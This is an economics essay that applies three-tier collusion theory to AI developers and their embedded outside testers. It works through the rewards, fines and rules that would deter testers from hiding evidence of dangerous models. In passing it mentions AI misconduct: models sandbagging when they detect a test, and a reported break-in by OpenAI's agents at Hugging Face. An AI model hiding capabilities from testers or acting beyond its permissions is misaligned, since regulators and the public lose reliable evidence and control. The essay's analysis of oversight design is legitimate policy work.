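# Collusion between AI developers and their testers: side contracts in three-tier regulation

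## The regulator, the tester and the developer

In the economics of regulation, collusion is a hidden agreement between an inspector and the party under inspection, at the expense of whoever relies on the inspector's report. Economists study it with a three-tier model in which a principal sets the rules, a supervisor inspects on the principal's behalf, and an agent does the work being inspected. An owner, a foreman and a worker are one example. In the testing of advanced AI models, the principal is the regulator, the supervisor is an outside tester, and the agent is the company that develops the model. Whether testers and developers might collude became a practical question in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers, agreed to let outside testers work inside their offices.

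In a hypothetical case, a tester finds two weeks before a release that the new model will write working code for breaking into hospital networks, and the tester keeps the transcripts. If the regulator sees them, it will delay the release by three months, costing the developer $100 million in sales. The tester earns a flat fee of $2 million for the job. The developer wants the transcripts kept from the regulator, and it can offer next year's testing contract in return without either side stating the deal. That contract would cost the developer $5 million and leave the tester $2 million better off after wages and computing bills.

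Such an arrangement is a side contract, meaning a hidden agreement, explicit or tacit, in which the developer benefits the tester in exchange for a favourable report. Its size depends on two quantities. The stake, V, is the amount the developer loses if the tester reports the evidence, here $100 million, and so the most it would pay to hide it. The transfer efficiency, k, is the value to the tester of each dollar the developer spends on a side benefit, and lies between 0 and 1. The follow-on contract costs the developer $5 million and is worth $2 million to the tester, so k is 0.4. At that rate, the developer could spend the full $100 million to give the tester a benefit worth $40 million, twenty times the fee.

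The transcripts are hard information, which the tester can conceal but not forge, because the regulator can put the same request to the same model and check the response. If the tester had reported only that the developer's safety staff seemed complacent, that would have been soft information, which no outsider can verify, so the tester could report anything. Real testing produces both, and whether a soft finding becomes hard can depend on the developer. Apollo Research, one of the testers now working with OpenAI, may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so publicly.

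### Why the regulator needs a tester

Mookherjee (2009) explains in his survey *Incentives in Hierarchies* that principals hire supervisors because they lack the time or expertise to inspect everything themselves. With AI, access is also a problem, since much of the evidence about a model's risks is held inside the developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues against publishing all of it, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company's answer is to show the material to outsiders and let them report their conclusions. An embedded evaluator is an outside tester who works inside a developer, with privileged access to its models, records and staff.

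Suppose the regulator has no tester and asks the developer directly. In the invented case, the developer knows about the flaw, and silence is worth $100 million to it. To get the developer to disclose the flaw voluntarily, the regulator would have to offer something worth at least $100 million, perhaps a subsidy or a lighter rule elsewhere. The profit that a party keeps because it knows something the principal does not is called an information rent. The threat of a later fine reduces this rent to the extent that discovery is likely and the developer can pay. A tester reduces it far more cheaply, because for $2 million the regulator learns what the developer knows.

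But the developer saves the same $100 million if it can win the tester over, so the rent that made the tester worth hiring is also what the two stand to gain from a side contract.

### What Tirole added

A two-party model has no place for that last step. It deals only with getting the agent to work hard or to reveal what it knows. A model can add a middle layer and still leave that step out. In 1978, Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz built a model of supervision in which supervisors, like other workers, slack unless somebody checks on them, so a large firm needs supervisors of supervisors. But as Mookherjee notes, the model assumes that supervisors honestly report whatever they find.

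The later literature on collusion between supervisors and the people they supervise builds on *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a 1985 paper by the French economist Jean Tirole that was published in a journal in 1986. In his example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and an engineer samples them, while the owner sees only that pieces arrive. If every payment is in the open, the owner can pay the engineer a flat wage, which gives him no reason to lie, and lower the worker's pay as the reported number of faults rises. She then does as well as if she had sampled the pieces herself, so the three-tier problem reduces to a two-tier one between owner and worker.

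If the engineer and the worker can pay each other without the owner seeing, they will send whichever report earns them the most together and divide the gain, whatever the true number of faults. Before, the owner could get all the information for one wage. Now she learns nothing from the report, however much she pays, so she would do better not to hire the engineer.

Tirole calls this an extreme example, and in it the engineer can forge his evidence. He adds that the result weakens if the owner can observe an outcome correlated with quality, because she can then tie the engineer's pay to it and give him a reason to press the worker. The hidden payments cost her nothing if the outcome is a sum of money and a risk-neutral supervisor can bear the entire gain or loss, because he then has nobody left to deceive. AI testers are far from able to bear the losses they would face. METR, a non-profit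 that evaluates the most capable models, employs fewer than 50 full-time staff (CNBC, 2026), and an organisation of that size could not pay for the damage from a dangerous release.

The flat wage, on the other hand, is common practice in AI testing. OpenAI promises in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that no payment to an assessor depends on the results. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks testers to refuse any reward contingent on their findings. A flat wage removes the tester's reason to lie for its fee, but it gives the tester no reason to turn down a favour, because the tester earns the same whatever it reports. In the bare model, a very small side benefit is then enough to keep it quiet, though conscience and reputation may well hold a real tester back.

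The favour need not be money. Tirole treats hidden transfers as cash for convenience but expects most of them to take other forms. A tester may even respond to a benefit that nobody has offered. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor might ask "Is my business going to dry up?" before publishing an unflattering report.

### The three tiers in late 2026

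Most AI testers are non-profits, such as METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio, but commercial firms have joined them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced in September that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would lead embedded evaluation inside Anthropic. OpenAI has brought in Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models. The British and American governments have their own institutes, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI has described cybersecurity evaluations that UK AISI ran on its models. These institutes come closest to the supervisor in the theory because they answer to a state.

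Private organisations do most of the embedded testing. Six METR employees have office space at Anthropic and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's pilot puts six people inside OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and Transluce's lasts six weeks (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). The agreements differ in who receives the findings.

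| Tester | Developer | Who receives the findings | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | The public, less narrowly defined redactions | CNA |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The public, if Anthropic approves publication | CNA |
| Faculty (Accenture) | Anthropic | No standard for reporting as of September 2026 | Anthropic |
| Transluce | OpenAI | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board in full; the public in part | Transluce |
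| Apollo Research | OpenAI | The public, in two reports, less redactions | Mowshowitz |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Chiefly OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication | Mowshowitz |

The third column lists no regulator. The developers also choose who carries out the reviews, which experts have described as a threat to independence, CNA reported. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for each staff member it sends to the company.

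### When the principal is weak or missing

A bank examiner works for the regulator, whereas an AI tester under a voluntary agreement often works on terms that the developer drafted. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, OpenAI is what the theory calls the agent, and it has hired the tester, its supervisor. The tester is the "Supplier", its findings are "Supplier Work Product", and it must obtain OpenAI's written approval before it publishes.

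Bargaining over such terms continued through the autumn. In early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what embedded testers could publish, according to unnamed sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. On either account, the developers were negotiating the rules of their own inspection without a regulator taking part.

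The three-tier model can still apply if the principal is whoever relies on the report (the public, customers, investors or a board), but several of its parts then work differently.

A published finding does not by itself hold back a release, so the stake, V, becomes whatever customers, investors and courts would do with the news. V can still be large. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general cited 80 incidents of "loss of control", including the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

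The standard theory of how to prevent collusion assumes a principal who can commit to a comprehensive contract and pay what it promised. That includes paying the tester a reward for evidence, and the reward must be worth more to the tester than the developer's favours. A scattered public can't commit to such a contract or pay the reward, and the developer has little reason to do so on the public's behalf.

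The main contract and the side contract can also be hard to tell apart. For Tirole, a reward is overt when everyone concerned knows the contracts and can take them into account. A developer that writes the tester's contract can include a right of approval that lets it silence the tester without a secret favour. It may want that right for honest reasons, such as protecting trade secrets, but to a reader who never sees the contract, the effect on the report can be the same as that of a secret favour. When testers publish their terms, as Transluce did, readers can check for such a right.

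A developer is also a kind of principal, since it has reason to want the truth about its own models. OpenAI gives protection against blind spots as one purpose of outside testing. A tester could therefore be frank with the company's engineers and still say little in public. Collusion in a voluntary arrangement would appear as a difference between what the tester tells the developer and what it tells the public, which few people can compare. OpenAI's board committee will be able to do so for the Transluce pilot because it receives the unredacted findings, but the committee is part of the developer's own governance.

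Lawmakers have begun to strengthen the principal. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the main American developers signed in September 2026, encourages them to take on an external auditor or evaluator. California went further with two laws, CNBC reported, one creating a framework for "independent verification organizations" and the other a state registry of AI auditors. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, also provides for such organisations. Fathom, a policy non-profit that helped to draft the bill's language, first proposed the scheme under which the government would license them. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that without government oversight, testers could come to depend on the large developers for revenue and start to rubber-stamp.

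### Collusion, error and shared belief

A tester may give a dangerous model a clean report for several reasons. It may have made an honest error, searching well but still missing the flaw, for instance because the model underperforms when it detects a test (known as sandbagging). A less able tester may have used the wrong method or misread its results. Or the tester may have found the flaw but judged it unimportant, because its staff trained in the same places as the developer's and hold the same view of acceptable risk.

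A tester colludes when it has the evidence, understands it, and withholds it to gain a benefit. One way to identify collusion is to ask whether the tester would have written the same report without the benefit. If so, there was no side contract.

Shared belief is the hardest of these to tell from collusion, and Tirole's own evidence for his theory shows the difficulty. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Parisian accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly and found that foremen told their superiors little and mostly sided with the employees. Tirole counts this as evidence of hidden coalitions. But Crozier also described cases in which common sense, and even the general interest, led a controller to falsify his information so that the group could get adequate results, and a controller could do that without being bribed.

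AI testing has similar ambiguities. Apollo Research had worked with OpenAI on several studies before its pilot, and people who have designed tests together may agree on what the results mean without any bargain. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays Reuters, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the Hugging Face break-in, while the researchers said that the main conclusions had not changed. Outside readers cannot tell from this whether the changes were ordinary editing or the result of pressure. The theory describes incentives, so it cannot settle the question either, and it is not evidence that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce or any other named tester has colluded with anyone.

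The causes call for different remedies. Rewarding testers for the evidence they report works when a tester has found something and is tempted to hide it. It does not help when the tester has missed a flaw, and a tester that shares the developer's outlook may not see that there is anything to report. To address this shared outlook, the AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to embed several organisations with different expertise, and to let them say publicly where they disagree with one another and with the company's own staff.

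## Setting a reward that makes hiding evidence unprofitable

To outbid the developer's favours, a regulator has to pay the tester a bonus for evidence on top of any flat fee. Tirole's 1986 model leads to a rule for the size of this bonus that depends on only two numbers, the stake and the transfer efficiency.

### Who knows what, and when

In Tirole's 1986 version, a worker's output depends on his effort and his productivity, which may reflect his skill or the conditions of the job. Productivity is either high or low. The worker knows which before he chooses his effort, but the owner sees only the output. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the worker's productivity and sometimes learns nothing, and the worker knows whether the supervisor has proof. A highly productive worker would like to pass for an unproductive one, because he could then produce the same amount with less effort.

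The owner first offers the supervisor and the worker a contract that fixes their pay for every combination of output and report. They may then agree on a side contract. Once the worker knows his productivity, he chooses his effort. The supervisor then makes a report, and the open and hidden payments follow.

The supervisor's evidence is hard, meaning it can't be faked, so a supervisor with proof can either show it or claim to have found nothing, while one without proof can only report finding nothing. In AI testing, the hidden fact is whether the model is dangerous, and the supervisor may or may not have proof either way, which gives four possible states.

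| The model | What the tester holds | What the tester and developer would like to report |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Proof of safety | The proof |
| Safe | Nothing | No choice: the tester can only report that it found nothing |
| Dangerous | Nothing | No choice: the tester can only report that it found nothing |
| Dangerous | Proof of danger | That the tester found nothing |

The developer and tester have reason to hide evidence only when it proves the model is dangerous. Proof of safety helps the developer, because a regulator that receives an empty report must allow for the chance that the model is dangerous and may impose precautions. In Tirole's workshop, the equivalent is proof that productivity was low, which explains a poor output that the owner would otherwise blame on laziness. Hard proof of safety is rare in AI testing, since failing to draw out a dangerous skill doesn't prove that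 the model lacks it. A tester can sometimes prove a narrower claim, such as that an alarming score came from a broken test.

The developer need not know about the evidence in advance. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) assumes for simplicity that the interested party does know, but adds that a supervisor with an incentive to collude could disclose its findings to that party.

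### The coalition constraint

To prevent a side contract, the regulator must ensure that in every state the tester and the developer together gain at least as much from the true report as from any other report they could send. Economists call this the coalition constraint. It is stricter than requiring that the tester alone not gain from lying, because the developer can share its gains with the tester.

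Let s be the extra payment that the tester receives from the regulator for reporting proof of danger. Since the developer would spend at most V on favours, silence can bring the tester at most kV, so it reports whenever

s ≥ kV.

Favours lose no value in the 1986 model, so k is 1 and the regulator has to match the whole stake. Tirole introduced this loss of value in 1992, in a simpler version that *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information* (Baliga, 1999) restates. In that version, an agent gains a fixed sum if the supervisor hides its proof, and the principal prevents this by paying the supervisor k times that sum for revealing the proof.

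Suppose the stake is again $100 million, but the regulator has barred follow-on contracts and each dollar the developer spends on its remaining favours is worth only 20 cents to the tester. Then k is 0.2 and the reward must be $20 million. If the regulator offered only $15 million, any favour costing the developer between $75 million and $100 million would leave both of them better off. At $20 million no such favour exists, but one costing $100 million would leave both indifferent, so a cautious regulator would offer slightly more.

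Bargaining power does not affect whether collusion is profitable. A tester that bargains harder gets more of the surplus, but a surplus exists only if kV is greater than s. Mookherjee, Motta and Tsumagari (2014), in *Weak Ex Ante Collusion and Design of Supervisory Institutions*, reach a similar result in a richer model, where the supervisor has only a rough idea of the agent's costs. They note that it bears on whether an agent should be allowed to select its own auditor, as AI developers now do. But they expect the result to fail if either side can commit in advance to how it will report if talks break down, as a developer could if it had a credible means of retaliating.

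### What the reward costs

The regulator pays the $20 million only when the tester produces evidence. If one model in ten is dangerous and the tester finds proof in half of those cases, the tester earns the reward in 5% of inspections, so the expected cost is $1 million per inspection. If the regulator had left follow-on contracts in place, with k at 0.4, the reward would be $40 million and the expected cost $2 million per inspection.

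This is an extra cost only if the regulator cannot recover it by lowering the tester's fee. A tester that cared only about its average income would accept $1 million plus the chance of a reward in place of a flat $2 million. In the 1986 model, where the parties sign before anyone has learned anything, the owner can make collusion harmless this way if the supervisor is risk-neutral, meaning that he values a gamble at its average. But in 19 inspections out of 20, a real tester would have to cover its wages and computing bills with the $1 million alone, and most would want compensation for the risk. A supervisor who looks only at the worst outcome ignores the reward when deciding whether to accept the job, so the owner pays it in full on top of his wage. Since k is 1 in that model, the reward then uses up everything that the evidence saves her, and supervision is worthless to her.

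Baliga works through the arithmetic for lossy favours, assuming that the supervisor is risk-neutral but his income cannot fall below zero. A supplier's costs are either high or low. Without a supervisor, the principal pays every supplier enough to cover the high cost. With one, she pays the low price whenever he proves that the cost is low, and gives him a fraction k of what she saves. If the two costs differ by $100 million and k is 0.2, each proof saves her $80 million after the reward. If each inspection has a 5% chance of producing proof, she saves an average of $4 million per inspection, and this amount falls to zero as k approaches 1.

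A regulator of dangerous technology can gain more from evidence than a lower price. If the evidence prevents a disaster, paying the tester for it can be worthwhile even when the developer's favours to the tester lose no value in the transfer, as long as the harm avoided exceeds the reward.

A reward for evidence would, however, conflict with the AI Evaluator Forum's rule against pay that depends on findings. The rule makes sense when the developer pays, since a developer would reward good news. A regulator's reward for proven bad news creates the opposite incentive, but it can still distort the work. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, argues that strong rewards for measurable goals put unmeasurable ones at risk. A tester that earned $20 million for transcripts and nothing for an opinion would have little reason to spend a week finding out whether the developer's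 safety staff feel free to object to a release.

### Why the regulator can do without side contracts

$20 million is a lot to pay a small organisation, but under certain assumptions the regulator can gain nothing by offering less and accepting that the pair will sometimes collude. Any result it can reach with a scheme that allows side contracts, it can also reach with one that leaves no room for them. This is called the collusion-proofness principle, and the proof works by writing the terms of the side contract into the regulator's own scheme.

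Suppose the regulator offers the tester only $8 million for reporting. The tester finds the transcripts, and the developer buys its silence with favours that cost $50 million and are worth $10 million to the tester. The model goes out on time. The regulator could produce the same outcome openly by changing its rules. If the tester hands over the transcripts, the developer pays a $50 million charge, the tester receives $10 million of it, and the model still goes out on time. The developer and tester are each as well off as they were under the side contract. Hiding the transcripts would now save the developer $50 million, but that would buy favours worth at most $10 million to the tester, who already receives that much for reporting.

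The regulator has gained the $40 million that the favours wasted, and it knows about the danger. Once it has copied the side contract, a sensible regulator would look for something better than allowing the model's release, such as the full delay with a $20 million reward.

The argument holds only if the regulator can do openly whatever the developer and tester can do in secret. It must be able to write a rule for every possible report, charge the developer, and keep its promise to pay the tester even when the payment is large. Under the voluntary agreements of late 2026, nobody has all of these powers.

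The regulator must also know V and k, and k must not change when the rules do. Mookherjee and colleagues point out that the early models simply assumed a cost of making side payments. If a higher reward led the developer to look for favours that the tester valued more, k would rise and the reward would have to rise too. The regulator also needs to know what kind of tester it has hired. If some testers would never take a favour, a reward large enough to deter the others can cost more than tolerating some collusion.

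The standard argument also assumes that the tester and the developer have already agreed to take part, so they can coordinate only on what to report. That is doubtful when they already know each other. Mookherjee and colleagues let the pair coordinate on taking part as well. They find that the principal still loses nothing by using only schemes that leave no room for side contracts, as long as neither side can commit to how it would behave if their bargaining failed. Hiring the tester is still worthwhile in their model, although collusion typically makes it less so.

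Finally, the formula assumes that the tester cares only about its own income. Mookherjee and colleagues show that the principal does worse the more the supervisor cares about the agent. In the example, a tester that counted each dollar the developer lost as a 30-cent loss of its own would keep quiet without a bribe unless the reward reached $30 million. The 30 cents is one way to measure the sympathy that can grow between people who have worked together for years, which banning favours does not reduce.

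### Adding detection and fines

The regulator may learn about hidden evidence in some other way, perhaps from an employee or a second tester. Let d be the probability that this happens, F_A the fine on the developer (the agent) and F_S the fine on the tester (the supervisor).

If the evidence stays hidden, the developer saves V. If it comes out, the developer loses V after all and pays the fine as well. Hiding the evidence is then worth (1−d)V − dF_A to the developer on average, which is also the most it would spend on favours. The tester receives k times that amount but must allow for its own expected fine, dF_S. The reward therefore has to satisfy

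s ≥ k[(1−d)V − dF_A] − dF_S.

If hiding evidence carries a 10% chance of detection, and the fines are $200 million for the developer and $5 million for the tester, hiding is worth $70 million to the developer ($90 million minus an expected fine of $20 million). Favours that cost the developer $70 million are worth $14 million to the tester. The tester's expected fine is $500,000, so the reward needed is $13.5 million, about a third less than before. The expected cost per inspection falls from $1 million to $675,000.

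With fines of this size, each extra percentage point of detection lowers the reward needed by $650,000, and at about 31% the regulator needs no reward at all. At a 10% chance of detection, it could also do without a reward by raising the developer's fine to $875 million. An extra dollar on the tester's fine lowers the reward by 10 cents, compared with 2 cents for a dollar on the developer's, because the developer's fine affects the tester only through the favours it would have received. But the tester is harder to fine, because even $5 million is two and a half times its fee, and a small non-profit might not have it.

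The formula treats both parties as risk-neutral, so that a 10% chance of a $200 million fine counts the same as a certain loss of $20 million. A more cautious developer or tester would take less to deter. The formula also assumes that detecting the favour reveals the evidence early enough for the regulator to act on it. If investigators uncovered the favour but never found the transcripts, or found them only after the developer had made its $100 million in sales, the developer would pay the fine but keep the sales, and the reward would have to be $15.5 million. On the other hand, if the regulator could also take the favour away from the tester on discovery, a reward of $12.1 million would be enough.

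The fines are for hiding evidence, so the regulator has to show that the tester had the evidence. A fine on every tester whose clean report turned out to be wrong would also punish honest mistakes.

### Lowering the stake

V depends partly on the regulator's own rules, and lowering it is the other way to make a side contract unattractive. Laffont and Tirole work this out for a regulated monopoly, with Congress as the principal, a regulatory agency as the supervisor and the firm as the agent. Congress can see the firm's costs but can't tell whether low costs come from good technology or hard work. A firm with good technology can therefore pretend that its technology is poor, reach the expected cost with little effort and keep the difference. The agency sometimes has proof that the technology is good, and the firm will pay to suppress it.

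Laffont and Tirole conclude that the threat of capture leads to weaker, or lower-powered, incentives for the firm, meaning that it bears a smaller share of the results of its own performance. If a firm's costs are $100 million lower than Congress believes and Congress pays a fixed price, the firm keeps the $100 million and has that much at stake in the agency's report. If Congress lowers the fixed price and reimburses 40% of actual costs, the firm keeps only $60 million. At a transfer efficiency of 0.2, the reward the agency needs falls from $20 million to $12 million. But the firm now keeps only 60 cents of each dollar it saves by working harder, so it saves less. Laffont and Tirole published the analysis in a journal in 1991 and included it in their 1993 book on procurement and regulation.

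In AI testing, the regulator can lower the stake by responding less severely to bad news. It might let the developer sell the model to a few approved customers while it repairs the flaw. If that reduced the loss from $100 million to $40 million, a reward of $8 million would be enough. The milder response would still have to contain the danger, and the developer would spend less on preventing flaws, just as the monopolist makes less effort to cut its costs. If the tester has a 50% chance of finding the flaw, a developer with a dangerous model expects to lose $50 million under the full delay but only $20 million under the milder rule.

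The regulator could also make its decision depend less on the tester's report. Tirole's 1985 paper argues that the threat of coalitions pushes organisations towards impersonal rules, which leave a supervisor less discretion to sell. An impersonal rule might make every new model wait one month before release, and two more months if the tester proves it dangerous. If each month costs the developer about $33 million, the stake drops to about $67 million and the reward to about $13 million. With a 5% chance of paying the reward, the regulator saves about $330,000 per inspection, but every developer loses $33 million, including the nine in ten whose models are safe. If dangerous models are rare, the rule therefore needs other benefits to justify it.

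Laffont and Tirole also observe that an interest group can suffer from its own power, because the principal changes the rules in response to it. In their model, the threat of bribery leads Congress to give the firm a less generous contract, even if no bribe would have been paid. An AI developer that could prove it had no means of rewarding testers might therefore face lighter rules, which gives it a reason to accept limits on favours.

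### When the evidence concerns effort

Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, studies a supervisor who monitors how hard the agent works, whereas Tirole's supervisor looks for proof of how productive the agent is. Kessler shows that if the supervisor can conceal evidence but not forge it, the possibility of collusion adds nothing to the principal's costs, whatever penalty the principal can impose on the agent.

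Her result differs from Tirole's because of how often the owner has to pay the reward. A worker's productivity is a matter of luck, so proof of high productivity will sometimes turn up however well the owner designs the contract, and the owner has to pay for it each time. Proof of laziness exists only if the worker has been lazy. If the supervisor's reward is large enough to rule out a side contract, a lazy worker can expect to be reported, so he works and the owner never has to pay the reward.

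Suppose the regulator requires developers to run a $10 million test of a model's safeguards before release, and the tester has a 50% chance of obtaining proof if a developer skips it. The penalty for skipping is a delay that costs the developer $100 million, and the tester earns $20 million for the proof. Bribing the tester is unprofitable, so a developer that skips the test saves $10 million but expects to lose $50 million from the delay. The developer therefore runs the test, and the regulator expects to spend nothing on rewards. The regulator's expected spending is $1 million per inspection when the tester looks instead for dangerous capabilities, which may appear in a model however careful its developer has been.

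Kessler concludes that a principal does strictly better by monitoring what the agent does than by auditing what it privately knows. A companion paper, *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships* (Kessler, 2000), finds that if nobody can forge the evidence, sufficiently precise monitoring lets the principal do as well as if she could see the agent's effort herself, even when the penalties she can impose are limited. How often the supervisor checks makes no difference in that case, so Kessler recommends accurate checks over frequent ones.

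This is a reason for an AI regulator to have testers verify specific actions, such as whether the developer ran a required test or kept a safeguard switched on. But the regulator first has to know which actions make a model safe, and a developer could take all of them and still produce a model that helps people break into hospital networks. Finding that out requires testing the model itself, and the regulator must expect to pay for that kind of proof.

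## Making the tester search as well as report

A $20 million reward stops the tester from hiding the transcripts once it has them. But getting a model to write working attack code can take days of expert work, and a tester that skips the work will also hand in an empty report. Economists call it shirking when someone does less than the job requires because nobody can see the effort.

### The reward for a careful search

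Suppose a careful search costs the tester $0.5 million more than a cursory one, in wages and computing. If the model is dangerous, a careful search produces proof half the time and a cursory one 10% of the time. Let c be the extra cost, q the probability that the model is dangerous, and Δp the gain in the probability of detection, here 0.4. Care then raises the tester's chance of earning the reward by qΔp, so it searches carefully only if qΔp times the reward covers the cost:

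s ≥ c/(qΔp).

With q at 0.1, the extra work raises the chance of a reward by four percentage points. It changes the result in only one inspection out of 25, so the reward must be 25 times the cost of the work, or $12.5 million. The $20 million that deters hiding is more than enough, as long as the developer doesn't offer a favour until the evidence exists.

The required reward rises as danger becomes rarer. If one model in a hundred were dangerous, it would be $125 million. The same problem arises in the earlier example of the mandatory safeguard test, in which developers comply and the regulator never has to pay. A tester that expects every developer to comply has nothing to gain from checking, and once it stops checking, developers can skip the test. The regulator could avoid this by also paying for proof that the developer ran the test. Proof of safety is rare in the search for dangerous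 capabilities, so there the regulator could occasionally send the tester a model with a known flaw. It can also pay at cost for any work it can verify directly, such as the number of test runs.

### Paying the tester not to look

In ex ante collusion, the developer and the tester make their side contract before the inspection, and the tester agrees not to look hard. (Mookherjee and colleagues use "ex ante" differently, for collusion over whether to take part.) Neither side knows yet whether the model is dangerous, so they bargain based on probabilities.

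A careful search raises the chance of a $100 million loss by four percentage points, so avoiding it is worth $4 million to the developer. At a transfer efficiency of 0.2, that buys favours worth $0.8 million to the tester, which also saves $0.5 million on the search. To outweigh the total of $1.3 million, the reward has to satisfy

qΔp·s ≥ k·qΔp·V + c, or s ≥ kV + c/(qΔp).

The first term is the reward that deters hiding, and the second is the reward for searching. They add up to $32.5 million, and the regulator's expected spending on rewards rises from $1 million to about $1.6 million per inspection.

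If the regulator offered only $20 million, the tester would expect to gain $0.8 million from a careful search and spend $0.5 million on it. Any favour worth more than the $0.3 million difference would persuade it not to search carefully, and a favour of that size would cost the developer $1.5 million. Once the transcripts existed, the developer would have to spend the full $100 million to get the tester to hide them. A deal made before the search is also safer, because fines for hiding evidence do not apply to a tester that never had any.

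A tester who accepts a favour for not searching could still search anyway. *Incentive Design in Three Level Hierarchies Under Moral Hazard* (Açıkgöz, 2018) notes that static models of collusion assume the parties can enforce their agreement, without explaining how. In AI testing, the developer can often see how much work the tester does because the tests run on the developer's servers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists audit trails of what evaluators do on a company's servers among the normal security safeguards. Unless the regulator receives the same records, the developer knows more about the tester's effort than the regulator does.

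A developer may also want a short inspection simply to release sooner. If three months of delay cost $100 million, a week costs about $8 million. If a careful search delays every release by a week, skipping it is worth $12 million to the developer, and the reward needed rises to $72.5 million. The regulator can remove this added incentive by fixing the length of the test period in advance, so that skipping the search saves no time.

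The formula also assumes that the developer knows no more than the tester. A developer that had already found the flaw in its own tests would pay up to $40 million to prevent a careful search. If the tester still thought the chance of danger was one in ten, the regulator would need to offer a reward of $212.5 million to outweigh that payment. If the tester took the generous offer as proof of danger, $21.25 million would be enough, because the tester would expect a careful search to earn the reward far more often. An informed developer therefore has reason to make its favours look routine.

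### When the regulator can ignore ex ante collusion

Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add ex ante collusion and a cost of supervision to Tirole's 1986 model. They find that if supervision is likely to produce information at a low cost, the principal can ignore both ex ante collusion and the problem of getting the supervisor to work. Otherwise, the principal has to widen the gap between what the supervisor and agent earn when the report is empty and what they earn when it contains evidence.

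In the AI example, s is the tester's part of that gap. If a careful search cost only $50,000 more than a cursory one and found proof in nine out of ten dangerous models, the search term would fall from $12.5 million to about $0.6 million, which a regulator would already have covered if it had rounded its $20 million reward up to $21 million. Their 2005 working paper of the same title adds that for some parameter values the principal can instead ignore collusion after the inspection. This is always true in the AI example, because any reward large enough to stop the developer from paying the tester not to look also stops it from buying the evidence.

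Açıkgöz reaches a less comfortable result in a model where the supervisor inspects the output of a worker whose effort is hidden. Preventing ex ante collusion always costs the principal extra in this model. If the pair agree to skip the inspection, the worker can slack off too, so they save the cost of both the work and the inspection. Suppose effort costs $10 and inspection $1, effort succeeds 80% of the time, and inspection yields proof half the time. By Açıkgöz's formulas, the principal expects to pay $25 in wages if it only has to prevent the pair from hiding evidence, and $36 if it must also prevent deals made before the inspection. An AI developer whose safety work affects the test results is in a similar position, because it has less reason to do that work if it knows the tester won't look hard.

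### Letting the tester search for something to sell

A tester that can take bribes to hide what it finds has a reason to search, so a regulator short of money might tolerate the bribes. *Corruptible Law Enforcers* (Mookherjee and Png, 1995) examines this idea with an inspector who monitors a factory's pollution and can be bribed. One surprising result is that a higher penalty for corruption may increase pollution.

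The AI example shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward is only $10 million, and a tester with proof bargains for a favour worth $15 million, halfway between the reward and the $20 million that is the most the developer could give. Four percent of $15 million is $0.6 million, more than the search costs, so the tester searches carefully and sells what it finds. The regulator then introduces a penalty for taking favours that costs the tester $6 million on average. The tester now bargains for $18 million and keeps $12 million after the penalty. Four percent of $12 million is $0.48 million, so a careful search no longer covers its cost.

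With the penalty, the chance that a developer with a dangerous model has to spend money on favours falls from 50% to 10%, though the amount rises from $75 million to $90 million. Its expected spending therefore falls from $37.5 million to $9 million, which reduces its incentive to make the model safe.

A slightly larger reward may not help either. According to *VI. Incentive Payments for Civil Servants* (2013), which summarises the model, small increases in the reward may only make the inspector demand a larger bribe, and ending corruption takes a large increase. If the regulator in the example raised its reward from $10 million to $14 million, the favour would rise from $15 million to $17 million and the transcripts would stay hidden. The sale would stop only when the reward reached $20 million. Mookherjee and Png conclude that bribery is an inefficient way to encourage monitoring and that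 society should eliminate it.

### Why the regulator should not simply do the search itself

The regulator could avoid side contracts with a tester by having its own staff do the testing. Strausz (1997), in *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship*, compares a principal monitoring an agent directly with one delegating the task to a supervisor. He assumes that the principal and supervisor are equally good at monitoring, that only the one who monitors sees the result, and that neither can commit in advance to monitoring. He finds that the principal gains by delegating because it can fine-tune incentives better and credibly promise a wider range of wages.

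The second advantage of delegation is that it keeps the principal from hiding good results to save money. Suppose the regulator has promised a developer $5 million if an inspection proves that its safeguards work. If the regulator carries out the inspection itself, it can avoid paying by claiming to have found nothing, and a developer that foresees this has less reason to build good safeguards. A separate tester, paid for proof of success as well as failure, has no such reason to hide success. The possibility of collusion limits the rewards the principal can use and so reduces this advantage, but Strausz finds that delegation remains profitable.

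He assumes equal skill, which credits an AI regulator with more skill than it is likely to have. But he studies an agent's hidden effort, so his result does not directly cover the search for dangerous capabilities that appear by chance.

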